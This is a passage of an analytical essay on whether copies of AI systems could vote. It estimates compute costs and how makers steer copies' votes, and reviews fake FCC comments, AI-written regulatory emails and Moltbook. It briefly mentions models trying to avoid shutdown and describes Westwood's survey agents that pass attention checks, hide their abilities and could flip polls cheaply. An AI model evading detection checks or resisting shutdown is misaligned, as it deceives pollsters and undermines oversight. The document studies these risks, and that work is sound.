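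What must be stored to preserve a voter also depends on what counts as one. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models have tried to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this would reassure an AI agent only if the preserved weights shared its goals. Similarly, if the voters are lasting agents with memories, an archive of model weights contains no voters, and keeping Nora on the roll would require preserving her memories as well.

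### A mind that runs ten times faster

If Nora runs ten times faster than a human, she experiences forty years between elections held four years apart. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. They also argue that a mind's gain from a longer life should be measured by the time it experiences rather than by clock time. By that measure, Nora has ten times as much at stake in the next four years as her neighbours, and might ask for ten votes.

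Democracies don't weight human votes by how long each voter will live with the result. A twenty-year-old will probably hear the airport's planes for decades longer than a ninety-year-old, but each gets one vote. Giving Nora ten votes would also let rich minds gain votes by buying faster hardware.

Schwitzgebel notes that an AI person who wanted many duplicates could save money by running them slowly. Hardware that could run one mind at full speed could run roughly ten at a tenth of the speed, if it had enough memory to hold them. If every mind had one vote regardless of speed, whoever paid for the hardware would get ten votes for about the price of one.

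An election office could try to avoid both problems by counting computation instead of minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers measuring the total amount of cognitive work, partly because this avoids deciding where one AI individual ends and another begins. That makes sense for estimating a population, but in an election it would amount to selling votes, because people could get more of them by renting more computing power from a cloud provider.

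### Where a copy lives

Most elections take place in districts, so an election office needs to know where each voter lives. A conversation that moves from New York to Texas to California between replies would be hard to assign to any one district.

If residence meant the location of the hardware, copies could move to wherever their votes were most useful. Suppose a buyer has 10,010 copies that all vote for a party expecting to lose ten seats by 1,000 votes each. Putting all the copies in one district would win only that seat, but putting 1,001 in each district would win all ten. This resembles gerrymandering, except that the buyer moves the voters instead of the boundaries. Americans registered in two states can also choose to vote in the closer race, but they have only two addresses to choose from.

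The problem of locating a mind without a body is older than computers. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) notes that Thomas Aquinas studied angels in philosophical detail. Aquinas thought an angel was in a place because it exerted its power there, and that it could not be in several places at once. An election office could adopt the first idea and treat a copy as living where it works. A copy that managed a town's buses would then live in that town, wherever its server was. The rule would be less useful for an agent that booked flights for customers in forty countries.

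The owner's address is easier to check. All 1,000 agents in the example would be registered at no more than ten addresses, and moving a server would not change them. But if companies owned the agents and the law used a company's state of registration, a huge number of AI voters might be registered in Delaware. An emulation could instead keep the last address of the person it came from, much as Americans abroad can vote where they last lived. That would work for Nora, but not for an ordinary AI agent, which does not come from a particular person.

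National elections without districts would remove the reason to move copies within a country. Israel, for example, elects its whole parliament from a single constituency. The government would still have to decide which copies belonged to the country. In her interview with Sebo, Luisa Rodriguez asks whether an AI system made in the United States would be an American citizen, and whether a copy sent to China would be Chinese. Sebo thinks it is an open question whether citizenship will make sense for AI systems at all.

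A census would also have to assign each copy to a state. Schwitzgebel imagines a rich AI person making a million duplicates the day before the count. The duplicates might gain their state a seat in the US House of Representatives, since each seat corresponds to about 760,000 residents.

### AI proxies for human voters

Some proposals avoid the problem of counting AI voters by having AI systems cast the votes of humans. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) suggests giving every citizen an AI agent that learns their political views and votes on all legislation for them. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents and step in whenever they liked. Lavi hopes this would make direct democracy practical, since few people have time to read every bill.

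In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe an AI proxy that would vote without asking its owner when it was confident of the owner's opinion, and ask questions when it was not. It could handle ballots with hundreds of items. They call letting proxies cast votes far more speculative than using them for advice, and no known public election allows AI proxies to vote.

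Copying a proxy adds no votes. If a resident of the airport town ran 4,001 copies of hers, the copies would still share one ballot. The proposal therefore rejects premise 2 without settling what an AI mind is. A company could still sign up 4,001 residents who never vote and give them free proxies biased towards the airport. But it would need to find 4,001 real, eligible people who did not care enough to check their proxies.

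The greater danger is that one company could supply most of the proxies. Suppose 60,000 of the town's 100,000 voters use the same supplier, and they split over the airport as the whole town does. The supplier then handles 31,200 votes against the airport. If its proxies wrongly cast 2,001 of those votes (about one in sixteen) in favour, the result flips. In a country where 30 million people used the same supplier, an error rate of 1 percent that always favoured one party would move 300,000 votes.

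The supplier might not intend this. Schneier and Sanders warn that a proxy could misunderstand its owner, be biased towards the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. They suggest that owners correct its mistakes and choose how often it should consult them. This would probably work for the airport, which people in the town care about, but it would work less well for the 200th item on the ballot, where the owner may have no opinion until the proxy suggests one.

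Proxies could also weaken the secret ballot. Lavi thinks people now care less about keeping their politics private, and might no longer need that privacy if power were widely distributed. But people choose what to post on social media, while a proxy would need to know the opinions they kept to themselves. An employer who gained access to the proxy's records could check how workers voted, as landowners could check their tenants' votes before Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872.

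Schneier and Sanders would also like AI systems to speak for children, animals and future generations when governments make policy, though they say the systems need not have votes. The distinction matters because the limit of one proxy per voter works only if it can be checked against a list of living people. If proxies for future generations could vote, nobody could say how many there should be.

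Residents could protect themselves by choosing proxies from different suppliers. Lavi points out that much of the technology is open source, so residents would not have to depend on the largest companies. But if several suppliers build their proxies on the same model, a bias in that model could affect all of those proxies.

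## What a bloc of copies would cost and how it would vote

A biased proxy can only misuse votes that people already have, but if AI systems had votes of their own, a buyer could add new ones. The argument from copying depends on this being cheap (premise 3) and on the buyer knowing how the new voters would vote (premise 4). These estimates apply real 2026 prices to a hypothetical electorate.

### What the buyer pays for

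Training a model is by far the largest cost, but a buyer of votes could avoid it by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. That is not the price of a single model, but it indicates how much a leading developer has to spend.

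Copying the weights takes little time or money. The weights of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, take up 500 gigabytes in the version that Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses for its estimates. Copying them over a 10-gigabit connection takes about seven minutes, and storing them costs about $10 a month if cloud storage is priced at 2 cents per gigabyte.

The buyer also doesn't need a separate file for each voter, because a server loads the weights once and uses them for many conversations at once. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can produce about 400,000 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6. If each instance gets 35 tokens per second, the minimum Epoch AI assumes a user would accept, one rack can run about 11,400 instances. The 4,001 extra voters who would win the airport referendum would need about a third of a rack.

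The buyer could rent chips to run the copies or pay a hosting company by the token. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $5.45 an hour for a newest-generation chip in November 2026, so a rack would cost about $392 an hour. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a price page for another open model, lists $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens for immediate answers. At those rates, a copy could read an 8,000-token ballot guide and write a 1,000-token answer for 1.5 cents.

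| What each copy does | One hour | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers one request a day, at Doubleword's prices | 1.5 cents | 44 cents | $5.30 |
| Runs non-stop on rented chips | 3.4 cents | $25 | $300 |
| Runs non-stop at Doubleword's prices | $1.83 | $1,300 | $16,000 |

The table assumes eight input tokens for every output token, 35 output tokens per second for a copy that runs non-stop, and no discounts. The figures for rented chips also assume that the buyer fills every rack and runs it as efficiently as Epoch AI expects, which an amateur probably couldn't do. The figures at Doubleword's prices are too high for a copy that mostly rereads the same text, because Doubleword charges a tenth of the usual rate for input it has already processed. That could reduce the hourly price from $1.83 to about 63 cents.

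These prices are for language models. Nobody knows what an emulation would cost to run.

For comparison, campaigns and outside groups spent about $5.5 billion on the 2024 US presidential race, or roughly $35 for each of the 155 million votes. An extra vote costs a campaign more than that average, since most of those people would have voted anyway. Running a copy non-stop on rented chips would cost less than $35 for a month and more than eight times that amount for a year.

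The comparison will probably shift in favour of copies. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the $16,000 copy would cost about $1,200 in a year and $95 in two. The trend comes from tests of maths, science and games, and it could slow. Chips have also become more expensive to rent. Sarı's median price for the newest generation was only $2.12 in October 2024. But a copy doesn't need to be good at maths or science to vote, so a buyer could use a much smaller model than either of the two priced here.

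Copies that already do paid work would be the cheapest voters, because customers would be paying for their computing. Epoch AI expects that data centres now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. A company already running 100,000 agents could have each of them read the ballot guide and vote for about $1,500 in total.

### Forty-three thousand votes

In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona by 10,457 votes, Georgia by 11,779 and Wisconsin by 20,682. Another 42,921 votes for Donald Trump, split so that he won each state by one vote, would have reversed all three results. The Electoral College would then have tied 269 to 269, and the House of Representatives would have chosen the president, with each state's delegation casting one vote. Republicans controlled most of the delegations.

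Suppose AI systems could have registered in those states and the buyer paid 2026 prices. If the copies only had to read a ballot guide and answer, all 42,921 votes would have cost about $620. Wisconsin's votes alone would have cost $300, as much as some Apple engineers may spend on tokens in a day, according to Epoch AI. If the law had required the copies to run non-stop for 30 days, renting the chips would have cost about $1.1 million. Running them for a full year at Doubleword's prices would have cost about $690 million.

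The highest estimate is about a million times the lowest, mainly because the estimates assume different requirements for copies to qualify. Requiring copies to run continuously would therefore be a real obstacle for a small buyer. It would be less of an obstacle for a presidential campaign, since even $690 million is only an eighth of what the two sides and their allies spent in 2024.

The price would also rise if the law required each voter to have its own loaded copy of the weights. A rack can hold only 26 copies of Kimi K2.6's weights, so each voter would cost about $15 an hour instead of 3.4 cents. The buyer would probably respond by switching to a smaller model.

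### Chips, power and time

Hardware hardly limits the number of copies if they only have to vote. One rack could write all 42,921 answers in under two minutes. Epoch AI estimates that all the latest-generation Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with requests of this length. At that rate, they could write 155 million answers in about eight seconds.

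Keeping 155 million copies running is much harder. They would need about 13,600 racks, more than a quarter of the 48,000 that Epoch AI counts. A month would cost $3.8 billion at Sarı's median price, but no buyer could rent that many racks at that price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a rental market early in the year with "high prices, and almost no availability". Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold.

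Manufacturers can't quickly make more advanced chips, because the chips need special memory and packaging. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both in 2025. Copies that do complicated work need more memory than copies that answer short questions. If each request had 128,000 tokens of input, the latest Nvidia chips could run only about 14 million copies non-stop.

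Electricity would matter at a similar scale. A rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, or about 10 watts per copy, around half what a human brain uses. The copies for Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin would need less than half a megawatt, while 155 million copies would need about 1.6 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* concludes that power is a less immediate problem for modest use of AI but could matter for very rapid, large-scale deployment.

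These limits make it hard to outnumber a whole country with continuously running copies. They would not stop copies from swinging a close election or outnumbering the voters in a town, and they are temporary. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* points out that companies can double the number of AI chips every year, which is impossible with the human population.

### When both sides buy

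The airport's opponents could buy copies too. Suppose the opponents have $1 million and the supporters $1.2 million, and both sides spend everything on copies that vote as intended. Without the copies, the residents would reject the airport by 52,000 votes to 48,000.

| Price of a copy | Copies for and against | Total votes for and against | Residents' share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 4,800 and 4,000 | 52,800 and 56,000 | 92% |
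| $25 | 48,000 and 40,000 | 96,000 and 92,000 | 53% |
| $2.50 | 480,000 and 400,000 | 528,000 and 452,000 | 10% |
| 25 cents | 4.8 million and 4 million | 4,848,000 and 4,052,000 | 1% |

The residents' preference decides the result only if a copy costs more than $50. At that price, the supporters' additional $200,000 buys 4,000 votes, equal to the opponents' lead among residents. If copies are cheaper, the side with more money wins. As the price falls further, the supporters' share of the vote approaches 54.5 percent, their share of the combined budget. At 25 cents a copy, the airport would win even if every resident opposed it.

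The two sides might not stop at these budgets. Economists call a contest in which everyone pays and only one side wins an all-pay auction. In the standard model with two bidders who value the prize equally, their combined spending is on average equal to the value of the prize. If winning were worth $20 million to each side, they might together buy 800,000 copies at $25 each, and the residents would cast 11 percent of the votes. (This ignores the opponents' head start, which is small compared with 800,000 copies.)

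Money already influences elections, but campaigns have to spend it on persuading people, which gets harder once they have won over the most easily persuaded. If copies of an AI system could vote, the four-millionth copy would add as much to the vote total as the first.

The richer side could still lose if it controlled its copies badly. At $25 a copy, the supporters would have 48,000. If 10 percent of those voted against the airport, the supporters would gain a net 38,400 votes, fewer than the 40,000 the opponents would gain from their loyal copies.

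### How a maker sets the vote

A language model gets its first political leanings from training. It learns to predict a huge amount of text, then developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites research in which models started near the political centre and moved left during this later training. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples that favour the airport, and every copy of the result would have the same leaning.

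Instructions are a cheaper way to influence the vote. Developers usually place a text called a system prompt before each conversation, and a maker could add a sentence to it telling the model to support the airport. The maker could also choose what the copies read about the issue.

A maker might not have to change the model at all. It could question a hundred agents with different memories and instructions, find one that already supports the airport, and copy it. Bostrom and Shulman warn of a similar problem with labour, where one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers want compliant workers. This could happen even if nobody had forced the original to comply.

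Exact copies tend to agree because they perform the same calculation. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token from its weights and the text so far. If the software always chooses the most likely token, two copies that receive the same text will give the same answer, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding. Chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so copies can disagree when a decision is close.

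*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) measured this kind of disagreement while testing how models choose an option for a group whose members want different things. Repeating the same prompt changed the choice in 8 percent of cases for a GPT model, 10 percent for Qwen and 20 percent for Claude. A bloc of 6,667 copies would be enough to win the airport referendum even if 20 percent of them voted against their maker's wishes. The maker could remove most of the randomness by changing a setting.

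### Ten thousand copies as two voters

Agreement among the copies helps the buyer, but it means that their votes provide little independent evidence about which choice is right. Statisticians measure this with the effective number of independent voters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between any two voters' votes over many questions. When *r* is 0, one voter's vote doesn't help predict another's, and when *r* is 1, they always vote the same way.

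*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the average vote. If a single vote has variance *v* (a measure of how much it varies from question to question), the average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*, because individual quirks cancel out. Correlated quirks cancel less, so the variance is larger, at *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent voters whose average would have the same variance.

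With 10,000 copies, the effective number is about 99 if *r* is 0.01 and about 2 if *r* is 0.5. It cannot exceed 1/*r* when *r* is above zero, so adding a million more copies at a correlation of 0.5 would still leave about two effective voters. The formula measures how much independent judgment is behind the votes, not how much power they have, since an election office would still count all 10,000.

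One argument for large electorates depends on voters judging independently. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if they do, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 10,000 such voters, each right 60 percent of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for correlated voters that replaces the real number of voters with the effective number. Suppose 10,000 copies were each right 60 percent of the time. By this approximation, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time if *r* were 0.01. If *r* were 0.5, it would be right only 61 percent of the time, so a town could do almost as well by asking one copy.

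The effective number does not fully determine how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* considers voters who all copy one shared opinion on some occasions and judge independently on the rest. If they did each half the time, the correlation would again be 0.5, but the majority would be right about 80 percent of the time, because it would almost always be right when the voters judged independently. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a large enough majority still finds the truth if whatever the voters share only adds noise and each remains more likely to be right than wrong, but more voters don't help if some situations mislead the whole group. For example, if every copy learned the same false figure for aircraft noise, 10,000 copies would make the same mistake as one.

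Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether the airport would make a profit. It is less useful for deciding whether the town should accept more noise in return for jobs.

### How alike language models are

Most experiments compare different models and still find a lot of agreement. Copies of the same model would presumably agree more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice tests, covering 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so using better models might not make a bloc's judgments more independent.

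Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for effective voters to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, while a simulation of independent voters with the same individual error rates predicted about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would probably never all have been wrong on the same pair.

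Mixing models from different developers hardly helped. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test. The estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable, but it suggests that humans also fall well short of Condorcet's ideal of independent voters.

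Forecasts and investment decisions produced higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made investment decisions on the same shares on the same days, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. The three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters, and their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, about as often as a single model.

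Even the figures for humans imply a small effective number of independent voters. If the errors of 100,000 residents had a correlation of 0.1, the residents would count as about ten independent voters. This weakens the claim that copies would ruin an electorate that otherwise judges almost perfectly. Copies could still do harm, because a bloc large enough to outvote the residents would reduce the effective number from about ten to one or two.

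In an experiment closer to a real election, Barmettler gave nine leading models the official descriptions of 48 Swiss referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused to vote 98 percent of the time when given only the short German summary, so the main comparison covers the other eight.

The models voted very differently. GPT-5.4 agreed with the Swiss public on 47 of the 48 referendums, although it may have memorized some of the results from its training data. Grok agreed on only 60 percent, mainly because it voted yes just three times. Mistral voted yes eight times. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so they seemed biased against change rather than against one side of politics. A buyer who wanted to stop the airport might therefore choose Grok.

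Barmettler also gave 66 models a survey that Swiss parliamentary candidates answer. The leading models from different families agreed with each other more than politicians from the same party did, and all the models clustered to the left of the average member of parliament. But a model's position on the survey did not predict how it voted on the referendums, where most models were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. A buyer of copies would therefore do better to ask one copy the exact ballot question, which would cost 1.5 cents, before paying for thousands more.

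### Parents and parties

People also vote in ways that others have shaped. Parents pass on their politics, and parties tell supporters whom to vote for. Shulman and Bostrom note that human cultures routinely use education, dialogue and admonishment to give children their values. If this doesn't disqualify human voters, it may seem unfair to disqualify an AI system because it was trained.

Parents have much less control over their children's politics than the maker of a model has over the model's. In a 1965 American survey, 59 percent of high school seniors had the same broad party leaning as their parents. Parents also can't inspect a child's opinions, restore an earlier version of the child or make thousands of copies of the most obedient one.

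A party's supporters can be as predictable as copies. In presidential elections, usually more than 90 percent of Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so predictability alone can't be a good reason to reject a voter. But a party has to find supporters who already exist and who can leave if it disappoints them, whereas a maker can create as many supporters as it can afford and may be able to stop them from changing their minds.

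The objection is a good argument against a law that excluded AI voters merely because somebody had shaped their opinions. It doesn't address the worry about copies, which is that somebody could both shape voters' opinions and create an almost unlimited number of those voters.

### When copies would drift apart

Copies with separate memories could disagree. Suppose half of the airport buyer's copies spend a year booking flights, and the rest handle complaints about aircraft noise. If they keep notes and read them before voting, the two groups could reach different conclusions. Instructing the copies to vote for the airport would make disagreement less likely, as would the maker erasing their notes the night before the referendum.

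Barmettler's results give some idea of how often new information changes a model's vote. The models voted on each Swiss proposal three times, first after reading a summary, then a longer description, and then the full text with arguments for and against. Depending on the model, all three votes matched on 81 to 96 percent of the proposals. If separate experiences changed the votes of 19 percent of the airport copies, the buyer would need 6,452 of them instead of 4,001. The bloc would cost about 61 percent more, but that would not stop it.

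Language had a larger effect on some models. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98 percent of the referendums, but Mistral did so on only half. Copies of Mistral that worked in different languages might therefore vote differently, unless their maker had them all read the ballot in one language, such as German.

Copies that have grown different might become more alike again if they talk to each other. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) cites a growing body of research in which AI agents became more alike during debates, even when their instructions gave them different personalities. This research covers short conversations, so it can't show how years of separate work would affect the copies.

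Copies seem more likely to keep disagreeing if experience changes their weights. Today's agents mostly keep their weights fixed and store what they learn as text, so an airport copy that lost its notes would go back to its original opinions. A copy that regularly trained on its own work could become a different model. An emulation would probably change in this way too, because a brain learns by altering its connections. The maker could still replace drifted copies with fresh ones. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to cause such turnover anyway, since owners could delete an outdated digital mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware.

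If the copies never drift, an argument that persuades one of them will probably persuade the others, provided the airport's opponents can show it to them. With human voters, the opponents would have to persuade each person separately.

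## Polls, comment files and online votes that software already enters

No election office has had to count AI voters, but people already use software to submit extra entries to counts that barely check identity, such as public comments on new rules and online opinion polls. These counts don't elect anyone, but they show what an extra entry actually costs, who notices it and how soon.

### Eighteen million fake comments

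American agencies generally must invite public comments before changing a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. Four years later New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as the journalist Tali Arbel (2021) wrote in *New York Attorney General*.

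Broadband for America, an industry group, paid for more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal, and a 19-year-old student in California submitted more than 7.7 million opposing it. James's office could not trace the source of another 1.6 million fake comments opposing repeal, many of which gave addresses outside the United States.

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents a comment. Most of the money came from three of the country's largest broadband companies, according to Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*. The organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

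The campaign against net neutrality had planned to find real supporters through marketing firms called lead generators, which collect people's contact details in return for offers. Law & Crime lists discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement" products among the rewards. People who wanted a reward would also see an invitation to join the campaign. But nearly every firm made up the responses. One firm, Fluent, produced about 4.8 million comments without asking anyone for consent, and another used stolen personal details posted online. One comment carried the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

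TidBITS (2021) reports that the student combined a website that generates fake names with a disposable email service. This required no marketing firms, and each comment probably cost close to nothing.

About 8.5 million fake comments supported repeal and 9.3 million opposed it, so they nearly cancelled out. Only about a fifth of all the comments were genuine. One student submitted almost as many fake comments as an industry group that spent $4.2 million, because false names cost so little that money hardly mattered. This suggests that the richer side would not necessarily win a contest to create voters.

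Outsiders noticed the fraud long before James reported on it. In May 2017 the data scientist Jeffrey Fossett found 440,000 identical copies of one comment, almost 40 percent of the file at that point, as Pressman (2017) reported in *Turns Out Almost All Non-Spam Net Neutrality Comments Support Rules*. That November another data scientist, Jeff Kao, used language analysis to find at least 1.3 million comments that repeated the same statement with synonyms swapped, according to Engadget's *Over 1.3 million anti-net neutrality FCC comments are likely fakes* (2017). The FCC still voted for repeal the next month.

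In 2021 Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, Opt-Intelligence $550,000 and React2Media $150,000. Three more firms agreed to pay a total of $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Two of those, LCX and Lead ID, had each invented responses for 1.5 million people. The firms had also used the method elsewhere, and LCX's fabrications went into about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the agency that manages offshore drilling.

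The settlements total about $5 million, more than the campaign cost. The broadband companies, which had paid 49 cents a comment, paid none of that sum. James found no evidence that the companies knew directly of the fraud, but she said the organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role.

### Whether the number of comments matters

*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, calls the reaction to fake comments "over-wrought" and argues that it misunderstands what comments are for. An agency is supposed to weigh the reasons and evidence people send in, not to hold a referendum. If it does so, a million copies of one argument should have no more effect than one.

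The industry evidently expected the number of comments to matter. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that Pai should be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". Still, the lawyers' point is a good reason not to treat the case as a stolen vote. Pai had wanted the repeal from the start and might well have gone ahead without any supporting comments.

The same defence would not work for an election, where officials have to count every valid ballot.

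### AI-written emails to an air regulator

The fake comments of 2017 were easy to find because so many used the same words. Bruce Schneier warned on his blog, Schneier on Security (2021), that AI was making it possible to generate large numbers of comments that seem genuine.

A case in California may be an example. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years on rules that would have put fees on gas water heaters and furnaces to encourage people to buy electric ones (KFI AM 640, *Bill Handel*, 2026). In June 2025 its board rejected the rules seven to five, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them.

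The comments came through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The Los Angeles Times discovered this through public records requests, and the agency's staff confirmed it, according to the story republished by Government Technology. Canary Media reports that a public affairs consultant with ties to industry hired CiviClick, and that environmental and health groups have asked state and local officials to investigate.

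The published accounts include no price per comment, and it is unclear from them how much of each email the software wrote or whether the people named as senders had agreed to send anything. If 20,000 residents asked a program to put their objections into words, the campaign was an ordinary petition with more varied wording; otherwise it was impersonation, as in 2017. No one can show that the emails changed the result, though two board members voting the other way would have reversed it.

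Fossett and Kao needed only the public text of the comments to investigate the 2017 case, but the Los Angeles Times needed records of how the emails had reached the agency. As AI makes the wording more varied, investigators will probably have to rely more on such records, and not every agency has useful ones. Claremont McKenna College quotes a US Senate subcommittee's finding that federal agencies could not determine whether people commented under valid identities.

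### Survey answers at five cents each

Online surveys often pay a small fee for each response, so people have a reason to cheat even if they don't care about the result. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Sean Westwood, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could pass for a human respondent.

Westwood gave the agent a new persona for each of 300 trials, with an age, sex, race, education, income, state and party drawn at random in roughly the proportions of the American population. One part of the agent read the survey page, and a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then chose an answer that fit the persona and its earlier answers. The agent could enter the answer with realistic reading times and mouse movements, typing one key at a time and making some mistakes.

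Survey companies use attention checks to catch people who aren't reading, for example by telling them to pick a particular answer. The agent failed only ten of 6,000 such checks. It also concealed its abilities by always declining when a question asked it to do something few humans could, such as write FORTRAN code or recite the US Constitution.

Completing each survey cost about five cents, while a typical survey might pay $1.50. That cost is similar to the estimated 1.5 cents for a copy that reads a ballot guide and answers once, so it offers some support for premise 3 (copies are cheap).

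The study also bears on premise 4, that a maker can set how copies vote. Without special instructions, 38 percent of the personas preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. A short instruction to favour the Republicans raised this to 97 percent, and one to favour the Democrats cut it to 1 percent. The agents still reported the same mix of party loyalties, so a pollster checking that mix would have seen nothing odd. If a buyer had this much control over AI voters in the airport referendum, the buyer would need 4,229 copies to win instead of 4,001.

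It takes far fewer fake people to flip a poll than an election, because each respondent stands for many voters. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 residents about the airport and finds 520 against and 480 in favour, the same split as in the whole town. Adding 41 fake supporters puts the airport ahead by 521 to 520, at a cost of about two dollars. Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was leading, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

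These are calculations, and nobody is known to have flipped those polls. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without entering them in a live survey. An attacker would need accounts with a survey company and would have to be selected for the right poll. Westwood thinks polls open to anyone are most at risk, and polls that choose people by postal address are probably immune.

### How many respondents are really AI

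Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity with a company that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over many surveys. One of them works for the survey company Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. Their distinction is still sound, and it matters for elections because people also have to get onto a voter list before voting.

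Measurements of AI-written responses in real surveys give mixed results. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human. The study flagged about 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders test its detection tool.

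Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried their tests for AI agents on 211 people who took the survey in person. The tests wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of them. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms, where the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers.

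The tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen them. They never caught an agent whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, but that agent cost $6.23 per survey and took almost three times as long as a human. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not earn money from surveys, but someone who wanted to influence a poll would not need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, 52 fake responses would cost about $324, very little for a campaign.

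Cheaper agents are improving too. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on a survey, running each one 40 times. The commercial agents cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. Three others used free models on a single computer, so each survey cost only electricity. The fastest typically finished in about five minutes, a rate of about 280 surveys a day. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. For instance, two commercial agents were always caught trying to paste text, while the free ones always followed an instruction invisible to humans.

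At least one real survey appears to have been swamped. Podiatry researchers opened an online survey in September 2025 and expected about 60 responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* reports that they had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. The sudden jump made the problem obvious, but an attacker who added only 20 responses would have been much harder to spot.

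### Moltbook, where each owner had 88 agents

Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents rather than people, launched in January 2026. Agents could post and vote other agents' posts up or down. The site soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents.

The security firm Wiz browsed Moltbook as an ordinary visitor and within minutes found a key that opened the site's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents belonged to only 17,000 human owners, about 88 each. Anyone could register millions more with a simple program, because the site did not limit how fast new agents could join.

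If Moltbook had held a vote among its agents on a change to the site, one owner could have outvoted all the existing agents by registering another 1,500,001. With one vote per owner, that person would have had one of about 17,000 votes.

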